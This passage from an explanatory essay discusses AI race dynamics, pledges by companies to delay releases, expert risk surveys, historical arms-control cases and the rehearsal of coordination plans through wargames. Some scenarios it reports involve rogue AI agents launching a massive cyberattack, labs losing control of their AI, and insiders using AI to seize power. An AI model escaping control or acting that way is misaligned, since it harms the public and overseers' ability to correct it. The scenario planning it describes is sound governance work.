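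The companies that held back also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before it announced the delay. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was near the top of the combined index, at most about two months after OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date or the plans behind it, and they won't see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post does accept that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus described the delay as a risk to the business,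 but after the listing Anthropic presented it as leadership on safety.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them that day, which forced many funds to buy the shares.

Amodei claimed a larger sacrifice in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If that is right, a company at the front of the race was willing to give up a good deal for caution. But this is his estimate of his own company's loss, just as the "real competitive cost" is OpenAI's estimate of its own.

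### The race to the top

Competition might also push companies to be more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and gains from it, giving the others a reason to adopt it too. They can copy safety methods that the first company publishes, and they may lose good employees or customers if they don't match its standards. Amodei doesn't use the term to mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

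Amodei's main evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a practice the company was known for. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

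This could work even if every company cares only about winning. Suppose a reputation for safety attracts such good researchers that a company recovers half the speed it loses through precautions. In the 2013 model, this has the same effect as doubling μ, the maximum capability. In a two-team race with the highest enmity, where capabilities are public and μ starts at 1, the risk of disaster would fall from 67% to 42%.

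The history of safety policies offers some support for this. After Anthropic published the first one in 2023, other leading companies wrote their own. But companies can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones. The mechanism also rewards only what outsiders can see, so an extra month of testing that nobody hears about probably won't impress a job candidate the way a published policy might.

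Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is the main objection in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, the strategy is a bad trade, because it speeds up rivals in return for precautions that wouldn't be enough. He adds that Anthropic doesn't have to be in first place to set an example. Amodei agrees, though he says the effect would be weaker from second place.

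Zvi likes the recruiting method but has some doubts about it as evidence. Candidates know that Anthropic looks for people who share its values, so they may say a safety practice attracted them when they came for the pay or the research. The rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. They might still adopt it, which would be good for safety, but the effect would fade if they found out why the candidates had really come.

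Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name a practice that a rival adopted after losing recruits, so it is hard to compare this pressure with the pressure to move fast. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Anthropic's decision to make pauses depend on its lead suggests that a good reputation doesn't fully make up for the disadvantage of pausing.

### What experts think of the danger

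Outside experts consider competition one of the most serious risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. One of the survey's 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

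Experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before. They thought this would fall to 7% if companies and governments took practical and cost-effective measures, one of the largest drops for any risk. The survey didn't specify the measures, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

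In this survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. One participant noted that losses would reach that level if a million software engineers each lost a $100,000 salary for a year. The 17% is therefore much less alarming than a 17% chance of mass death.

The figures for competition also come from a small part of the panel, because participants rated only the risks they claimed to know about and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. When all participants could choose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

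Saeri and colleagues interpret the results as a collective action problem. A developer that slows down to secure its model's weights bears the whole burden, while most of the benefit goes to society. They cite Anthropic's dropped pledge as an example of how self-regulation can fail. This is reasonable, but the survey measured what experts believe about competition rather than how companies behave. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, so most could not have seen from the inside how such a company decides what to test and when to release.

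### Telling rivalry apart from other causes

A company without rivals might still neglect safety. It might want to earn money sooner, its managers might underestimate the danger, or nobody might know how to make the system safer. An agreement with rivals would do little about any of these, so its value depends on how much of the problem comes from competition.

One way to find out would be to compare how long a company tests its models when a rival is about to release one and when no rival is. If it tested for five weeks in the first case and eight in the second, the difference would be evidence of competitive pressure. But the models tested for five weeks may have needed less testing anyway if they were only small updates, so a fair comparison would have to use models that were about equally new and powerful.

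Researchers could also study whether companies take more care when they have a longer lead, as the 2013 model predicts. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. It kept Mythos back for four months when it had, by Amodei's account, a lead of several months, which fits the prediction. But it also delayed pretraining in November, when its best model was only three points ahead of OpenAI's on the combined index. Two decisions by one company are too few to show whether the prediction holds, and index points are a poor measure of a lead.

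Internal records would be better evidence. If a manager shortened a test and wrote that a competitor was about to release a model, there would be little doubt about the reason. But companies rarely publish such records, and when they explain a weaker policy in public, they may prefer to blame their rivals because this sounds better than saying that safety was too expensive.

The information companies publish gives a distorted picture. They announce their pauses, which make them look responsible, but have no reason to announce a test they skipped. Critics search published policies for weakened promises and may miss better practices inside the company. The record of 2025 and 2026 shows that developers take their rivals into account when they write safety policies and sometimes slow down anyway, but it can't show how careful they would have been without rivals.

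The companies have trouble judging one another too. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. To compare testing times, an outsider would need to know when each company began testing a model, when it planned to release the model and when it actually did. Usually only the actual release date is public.

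## The case for building strategic expertise early

Even with better information about rivals, reaching an agreement would require someone to predict how they would respond to an offer, write terms that each side could check, and get the people in charge to listen. Strategic expertise is knowledge of how developers and states are likely to act around AGI, and skill in designing agreements among them. Few people have it, and researchers disagree about how much effort to put into building it before any government asks for an agreement.

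### What strategic expertise consists of

Part of strategic expertise is forecasting. A negotiator would want to know, for example, whether Google would slow down if Anthropic and OpenAI did. Another part is knowing which promises outsiders can check. Inspectors can check a promise to test every new model for eight weeks if they can see when testing began, but a promise to "take safety seriously" is too vague to check.

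Experts also need decision-makers' trust. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, estimates in *AI Governance* (2020) that about 80% of the value of research in this field comes from something other than the written answers. Doing the research makes people more competent and gives them credibility and contacts, so they are ready to help when a decision is due. The 80% figure is a guess by someone who ran a research centre in the field, and it would be hard to test.

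Much of the early work was figuring out which questions to ask. Dafoe's colleague Carrick Flynn called this "disentanglement" research, meaning research in a field so new that its concepts, questions and methods are still unclear. *How would you define disentanglement research* gives policy researcher Helen Toner's shorter definition, "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries". For example, "How do we stop an AI race?" is too vague to research, but an engineer can study whether inspectors could tell a training run from ordinary use of the same chips.

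One reply to Flynn, in *AI policy is important, but we don't really know where to begin*, comes from someone with experience of medical institutions, who argues that if ten clever outsiders theorised about such an institution, an insider could refute them within minutes. The same may be true of governments and AI companies. If so, experience inside a ministry might be worth more than conceptual skill. That would be another reason to start early, since such experience takes years to gain.

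Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, lists six conditions that would make international cooperation on AI more likely. The right-hand column below shows how early work might help with each.

| Condition | What early work could do |
| --- | --- |
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Give them the same evidence of the danger |
| They trust each other | Keep their experts in contact |
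| They roughly agree on what the agreement should say | Draft and compare simple texts |
| Each can check compliance easily and quickly | Develop and test inspection tools |
| Being cheated would do little immediate harm | Find ways to detect cheating before it pays off |
| Neither has much to gain from cheating | Design penalties and ways to share benefits |

Dafoe thought AI looked worse than other fields on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about trust, because China and the West had better relations than the rivals in earlier arms races. That hope is harder to share now that the White House has titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Preparation also can't do much if a government prefers racing to safety.

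### Decisions may come faster than people can learn

Suppose a government needs 24 months to train inspectors but will have nine months between the first clear sign of danger and the point when it must act. It would have to start training 15 months before the sign appears, when sceptics can still reasonably argue that there is nothing to inspect.

Strategic expertise becomes harder to build as AI progresses. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, capabilities would grow about 11-fold in software and 28-fold in cybersecurity during a two-year training course.

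But fast progress also makes some expertise outdated. Someone who learned about the best tests for AI models in 2024 would have had to relearn much of it by 2026. Knowledge of how the Chinese government makes decisions, or how inspectors gain access to a military site, stays useful longer. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for diplomacy and institutions than for the details of current AI systems.

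Nobody knew how much time there was to prepare. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked Dafoe how soon the world needed solutions. He cited a survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave machines about a 10% chance of beating people at every task within ten years, and about 30% within 25 years. On those odds, most experts trained early would probably have waited a long time to use their training, but a government that didn't prepare would have been taking a one-in-ten risk that such machines would arrive within ten years and find it unready.

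### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may find it easier to agree while any of them could still win. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued for early commitment in a 2018 paper on policy for superintelligence, and Dafoe's research agenda applies the idea to promises to share future wealth. People care less about distant gains than immediate ones, so promising part of a future fortune is a small sacrifice today. A second trillion dollars is also worth less to its owner than the first, which makes sharing it easier. And anyone who signs might lose the race and benefit from the promise.

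Suppose two companies are competing for a prize of 100, and each values its share at the square root of that share. If each has an even chance of taking everything, each can expect a value of 5 (half of 10). An equal split is worth about 7.1 to each, so both should agree to split the prize.

If one company has a 75% chance of winning, it can expect 7.5 from competing and will refuse an equal split, but it would accept a share of 57. Its rival can expect only 2.5 from competing and would accept as little as 7, so a deal is possible, but they have to bargain over how to divide the rest. If each wrongly believes it has the 75% chance, both demand at least 57 and they can't agree.

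It may be partly too late for the United States and China to make this kind of deal, because both know who is ahead. The leading American companies are much closer together in the race, so each still has good reason to insure itself against losing.

Making the winner pay is the harder problem. Once a company has won, it gains nothing by sharing, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the courts. An early promise to share therefore does little good unless somebody can still enforce it after the race.

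### Political openings are short

In a crisis, governments may adopt ideas that would normally seem naive. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* identifies a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics as two conditions that make this more likely. Officials may then have only a few months to act, which favours proposals already written. GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance* describes much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions.

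Officials may adopt a bad proposal if nobody has prepared a good one. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

A crisis can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower's administration didn't want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the satellite wasn't important. Within months, public alarm pushed the United States to reorganise its technology policy and create ARPA, a military research agency. If a Chinese AI model caused similar alarm, Congress might fund a crash programme instead of supporting an agreement.

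A proposal that is ready isn't necessarily a good one. Two days after the November 2026 midterm elections, the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress asked the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Companies can afford to have proposals ready at all times. Early work by independent researchers would at least give legislators something to compare those proposals with.

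### Tools take years to develop

Congress could pass a law limiting AI research within a week, but nobody could enforce it without a way to detect violations. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 28, 2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that companies and countries might need to gain time, but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

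The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the total later passed 1,200. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported sympathetic responses from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability progress without halting it, and the employees asked only for the ability to do this. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that people could therefore sign without believing it was time to slow down.

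The signers disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. So the statement is good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would support using it.

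Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make the stronger proposal that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Building the switch wouldn't commit anyone to using it. Governments could use it for anything from an emergency response to a moratorium lasting decades, and those that doubt the extinction risk could still use it against terrorists or rogue AI systems.

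Barnett and Scher say building the Off Switch would probably take "months or more", a much vaguer estimate than "years". They also admit that no detailed design exists, so nobody can give a reliable schedule. Fist and colleagues are less sure that pacing would be worthwhile, but they say their preferred version will be impossible without preparation now.

A government with the power to stop AI projects might misuse it, for example against its political opponents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world will need to slow AI down, and that having the tools to do so would then be worth 50. Suppose also that building them costs 1, and that there is a 5% chance of misuse, which would do 20 in damage. The expected benefit is 5, and the building cost plus the expected damage is 2, so the tools are worth building unless the chance of misuse is 20% or higher. Barnett and Scher think careful design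 and joint enforcement by many countries can keep this risk low, but that is hard to judge without a detailed design.

### Late planning: the Baruch Plan

The American plan for international control of atomic energy came late. In early 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a small group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer took about two months to work out the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in which they proposed that an international authority own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to negotiate, added punishments that no country could veto and presented the revised plan to the United Nations on June 14.

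Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) explains that the plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit intrusive inspectors in return for a promise that the United States would give up its bombs later. The two sides argued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957.

More time might have helped. Dafoe thinks Baruch distorted the original report and argued for it badly, and an experienced negotiator might have done better. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical plans can attract broad support that is "tenuous and cynical". Some of the support in 1946 might have disappeared as soon as the plan required sacrifices from anyone.

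But late planning wasn't necessarily to blame for the failure. Dafoe holds Stalin largely responsible and doesn't consider the episode a clean test of international control. Some people had also thought about the problem early. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and in 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. Churchill distrusted Bohr, and the two leaders decided to keep the project secret.

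### Early planning: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against each other's missiles. American strategists had begun working out the reasons more than ten years earlier. Defences could make both sides build more weapons. If a country wants 50 missiles to get through after an enemy attack, and the enemy builds 100 interceptors that each stop one missile, the country needs 150 surviving missiles instead of 50.

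American and Soviet scientists discussed such ideas at private conferences throughout the 1960s. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Formal talks began in 1969, and the resulting treaty limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each. Each side could check the other by satellite, which had become possible long before the treaty. The United States took its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory in 1960, for spying.

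Dafoe's agenda cites a 1992 article by the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who gives the American experts much of the credit. The case shows that an idea can take a decade to reach the people who must agree to it, but it is weaker evidence that the experts caused the agreement. Both governments had other reasons to limit missile defences, which were expensive and didn't work well. By 1972 the two sides were also roughly equal in nuclear strength, whereas in 1946 only one of them had the bomb.

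The treaty also required much less than the Baruch Plan would have, since both countries kept their missiles. Signore Galilei suggests that partial measures may be more realistic than giving one body a monopoly on a dangerous technology. Experts with ten years to prepare may be better at finding such measures, but they may also spend the time perfecting a plan that no government wants. Even a well-prepared agreement can end when one side no longer wants it, as this treaty did when the United States left in 2002.

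Both cases may also make control look easier than it would be with AI. Dafoe points out that the most dangerous steps in making nuclear weapons are fairly easy to separate from peaceful uses, while a powerful AI system built for one task can often do another. AI is also far more valuable to the economy than nuclear energy, so giving up part of it would cost more.

### Early plans may rest on wrong forecasts

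Dafoe himself predicts that any plan for controlling AI written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail". AI progress has surprised him before. For years he told friends that there was still time because machines couldn't beat people at the board game Go, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo started doing so.

His answer is that writing a plan teaches people things they can use even if events turn out differently. Someone who has tried to draft an inspection agreement knows which clauses cause trouble, even if the AI systems in the draft are never built. This is plausible, and it is why the next stage of preparation involves rehearsal as well as drafting. But it also makes the case for planning hard to disprove, because supporters of a failed plan can always say that they learned something from it.

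Wrong forecasts do less harm if the preparations are useful in many futures. Fist and colleagues recommend only measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. Giving the government more technical staff would pass this test. A treaty that fixed today's computing thresholds for 30 years wouldn't, because better methods might soon let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power.

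### Talk of a race may start one

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race for strategic advantage could itself raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners. Dafoe gives the example of Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which security experts took seriously. It seems to have been an offhand comment to students about their science projects, and Putin also said that Russia would share its AI with the world.

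A strategist who tells a government that AGI could bring world domination may make that government want AGI more. The danger is probably greater in Beijing than in Washington, where officials already talk about winning a race.

Planners can reduce the danger by emphasising accidents that would hurt every country, and by studying how to verify compliance with an agreement, without claiming that a rival is about to win. But they can't avoid discussing races altogether, because an agreement to stop racing has to define racing.

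### Planning may serve the leading companies

If every developer slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. Fixed costs can also protect big companies. A safety rule that costs $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* work for frontier developers, and one of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

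Suspicion of the leader could also prevent an agreement. In 1946 the Soviet Union had reason to see the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. China might see a pacing agreement the same way if the United States proposed it while several months ahead.

Fist and colleagues try to guard against this by rejecting measures that would concentrate power in a few companies or put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Early planning makes such checks easier, because smaller companies and other countries have time to object. In an emergency, officials are more likely to call the few companies that understand the systems. The objection is a good reason to care about who does the planning, but waiting would probably give the leading companies more influence.

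### Safety research may be a better use of people

Someone who spends five years studying treaties could have spent them learning how to make AI systems safe. If researchers found a way to do that with little extra time or money, racing would be much less dangerous and the world might not need an agreement. Dafoe accepts that the two kinds of work can replace each other to some extent, since progress on one reduces the need for the other.

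Technical safety research and strategic expertise can also support each other. Technical researchers may find ways to verify an agreement, and people who understand competition can tell technical researchers which safety methods developers would actually use. In some of the race models, a partial improvement in safety raises the total risk, so safety research without an agreement could backfire.

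A person's best choice also depends on what others are doing. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, reports a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. They considered leadership, policy expertise and media work more neglected than research. The group is small and has similar views, but the conclusion makes sense for people with other skills. A diplomat who speaks Chinese would probably contribute more to an agreement than to machine learning.

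### Which early ideas people had taken up by 2026

A few ideas from before 2024 have become law or company practice. Dafoe's 2018 agenda mentioned whistleblower protection, which is now included in California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026. The safety policies that companies began publishing in 2023 are still in use, although Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause.

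Other ideas have attracted support, but no one has carried them out. In 2018 Dafoe called for research into agreements that let each side check the other's compliance. Eight years later, Fist and colleagues were still recommending faster work on technology for agreements between parties that don't trust each other, and the employees were asking Washington for much the same thing. GovAI listed the Windfall Clause, the profit-sharing promise that Bova and colleagues modelled, among the topics in its report for 2020, but no frontier developer appears to have adopted it. The most ambitious option in Dafoe's agenda, an international agency that controls the most dangerous AI development, doesn't exist either.

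The ideas that succeeded were mostly ones a government or company could adopt alone. The others would require rivals to act together, or a winner to give up a fortune. Even the successes don't prove that early writing mattered, since other industries had whistleblower laws long before anyone proposed them for AI.

If Dafoe is right that most of the value lies in people, a list of adopted ideas will miss much of the effect. He later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours. The job gives him the kind of access he recommended, but Google DeepMind is one of the companies an agreement would have to restrain, and outsiders can't tell how much his advice has changed its decisions.

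## How a coordination plan is drafted and rehearsed

A coordination plan specifies in advance who will do what, on which signal, and how the others will check. To write one, planners list the parties and what each fears, choose the situations to prepare for, and write out the steps. They then look for points where someone would gain by defecting (breaking the agreement), rehearse the plan with people who have done the jobs in it, revise it, and decide who may start it. People have tried most of these stages for AGI, though usually one at a time.

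### Listing the parties and their fears

A leading developer may fear giving up its lead for nothing, while the runner-up fears that a slowdown will keep it in second place. A government may be more afraid of a foreign rival than of an accident. If a plan deals only with the danger from AI, these other fears give each party a reason to look for a way out of it.

Outsiders can easily misjudge what a party fears, so it helps to bring people from different fields together. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, held a workshop on AGI and the great powers with about 50 participants. They included researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, along with specialists in security, law and China. Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, two of the three people behind the 2013 race model, also took part.

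*Artificial General Intelligence*, the white paper that followed, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, warns that parties may use the same words for different things. A Western planner might define "good AI" as AI that respects human rights, but China's government understands human rights differently. Americans also tend to describe China as a single actor with one aim, when its agencies and companies want different things. A plan that lists "China" as one party may overlook the people who would have to carry it out.

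The workshop produced sensible but very general advice rather than a plan. It recommended that rivals first cooperate on concrete issues where little is at stake, and that experts and decision-makers build enough trust to coordinate quickly in an emergency. The participant list includes no serving American or Chinese officials, and the white paper acknowledges that its authors' mostly Western backgrounds limit it. A workshop like this can make an informed guess about what the Chinese government fears, but someone would still have to check that guess with Chinese officials.

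### Choosing the situations

Planners can't prepare for every possible future. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties about AI into five contrasting stories. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, so choosing five takes a lot of judgement. The stories leave out any British government response, so officials can test different policies against them.

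A coordination plan needs something narrower, such as an event that could happen on a particular day. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control, and lists five events it should have plans for:

- The project pauses because of an imminent catastrophic risk.
- A nuclear-armed rival threatens to attack.
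- China builds AGI first, or is about to.
- A foreign state steals a model's weights.
- People inside the project try to use its AI to seize power.

These events call for different responses. If the project pauses, Hastings-Woodhouse wants the United States to tell China, show it evidence of the danger if possible, and start talks on a treaty. If model weights are stolen, a government might want to say nothing until it knew who had them. One general plan for "AI emergencies" would therefore be little use to whoever has to respond first.

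### Writing out every step

A plan that looks complete can turn out to have gaps when someone has to say exactly what happens and when. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing the best it can for itself, given what the others are doing. If an actor could do better, the writer has to let it do so or explain why it doesn't.

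Many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do next if China were a year behind. It could sabotage Chinese projects, offer China a deal, or just enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Somebody who can't choose among these hasn't planned how to use the lead.

The method can also show that a proposal misses the main problem. Suppose a company's AI makes its research 50 times as fast, the company isn't sure it can trust the AI, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes AI companies pay for any damage they cause may have prevented some risky products earlier, but the AI Futures Project doubts that it would do much at this point. If the company loses control of its AI, there may be no court left to award damages. Supporters of such laws can reply that they are worried about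 a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI, which would clarify what the two sides disagree about.

The AI Futures Project found a mistake in its own work while writing *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. It wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI systems became better than the best programmers, but realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its advice about what governments should do now. A short policy paper could easily have called for "a verified pause" without anybody noticing that the technology was missing.

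Writing a story has disadvantages too. A story follows only one path, and people tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Readers may argue about minor details, and busy officials may not read it. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends adding a short list of the main ideas, asking outsiders to review the story, and writing several stories that start from different assumptions. It also treats the story as a minimum test, so a plan should be rejected if its proponents can't write one, but writing one isn't enough to justify adopting the plan.

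### Finding where a party would defect

Once the steps are drafted, planners can ask what each party would gain by breaking each one and how soon the others would notice. It helps to have critics do this, because planners usually want their own plan to work.

Readers looked for weaknesses in Plan A when the AI Futures Project published it. One worried that slowing the growth of data centres wouldn't stop researchers from discovering a much more efficient way to build superintelligence. He wanted to restrict what researchers could publish, and to have Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories and vice versa. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any such discovery, and each could secretly use it. The first reader replied that this would still be very bad, but that any delay was worth having.

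A commenter on the scenario-scrutiny article objects that leaders don't always follow their country's interests. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television, neither country's incentives would change, but American policy might. The AI Futures Project accepts that people sometimes act against their own interests, and asks only that writers explain why when this happens in a story. But human players are more likely than a writer to think of such an insult, and they also misunderstand one another, hold grudges and run out of time.

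### What happened in 43 simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team deploys the most powerful kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

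*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Races often ended in rushed negotiations, which usually failed to produce terms that both states could accept. Only a few games led to an agreement to slow down or to build the most powerful AI together. After an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply or defect. The facilitator made defecting harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected.

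The companies spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. No team delayed deploying the most powerful AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. This may be partly an effect of the game, because a team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win, whereas a real company could deploy its system a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold models back in 2026, but they could expect the race to continue afterwards.

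In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The facilitators came to think that an agreement would often have to guarantee the losing states their independence and form of government. A plan that dealt only with unsafe AI would give the runner-up no such guarantee, which is one reason the list of fears matters. Players also often abandoned earlier agreements when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so a plan probably needs to survive a change of government.

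These results have serious limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they had filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were Europeans or Americans, who had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The designers also designed the game so that companies could race ahead of any government that didn't act early, so the results can't show that this would happen in reality. The games are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for estimating how often it would.

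### Crisis exercises for officials

RAND runs shorter exercises about what the US government would do in an AI crisis. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, chosen for their professional experience and knowledge of institutions. They usually play senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to do, get an update, and then decide again.

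In late 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government help. To respond, the players needed to know whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. They disagreed about what to do if it was true. Those most afraid of falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with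 China.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a massive cyberattack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found in four runs of the exercise that players wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Players also wished they had a detailed plan for finding the affected systems and shutting them down, and said that the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a later *Infinite Potential* report on a biological scenario, suggest response plans.

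RAND's exercises are good at revealing what officials would need to know but less good at testing an agreement, because every participant plays the American government. There is no Chinese team to reject an offer and no company to hide a model. *Intelligence Rising* does have rival teams, but it covers years in an afternoon, which leaves little time for the details of any one day. A serious rehearsal would probably combine the two, with rival teams working through the first few days hour by hour.

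Other governments have started to take part in exercises. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full day of scenarios with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing the hardest cases immediately.

### Revising the plan and deciding who can start it

After a rehearsal, planners should revise the plan and test it again with different people, since the first group already knows where the problems are. They also need to keep the plan up to date as AI changes and officials leave. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a permanent Intelligence and Scenario Planning Division to do this for the US government. It would track China's progress and keep plans ready for her five events. She would keep the division separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate China's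 progress to justify going faster.

She wants these plans to be as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, America's plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. But the original version of that plan would have had the United States attack China along with the Soviet Union, even if China had stayed out of the war, because the planners had designed everything as a single operation. Detailed plans save time but can leave leaders with fewer choices, so a planning unit should write alternatives for the most important decisions.

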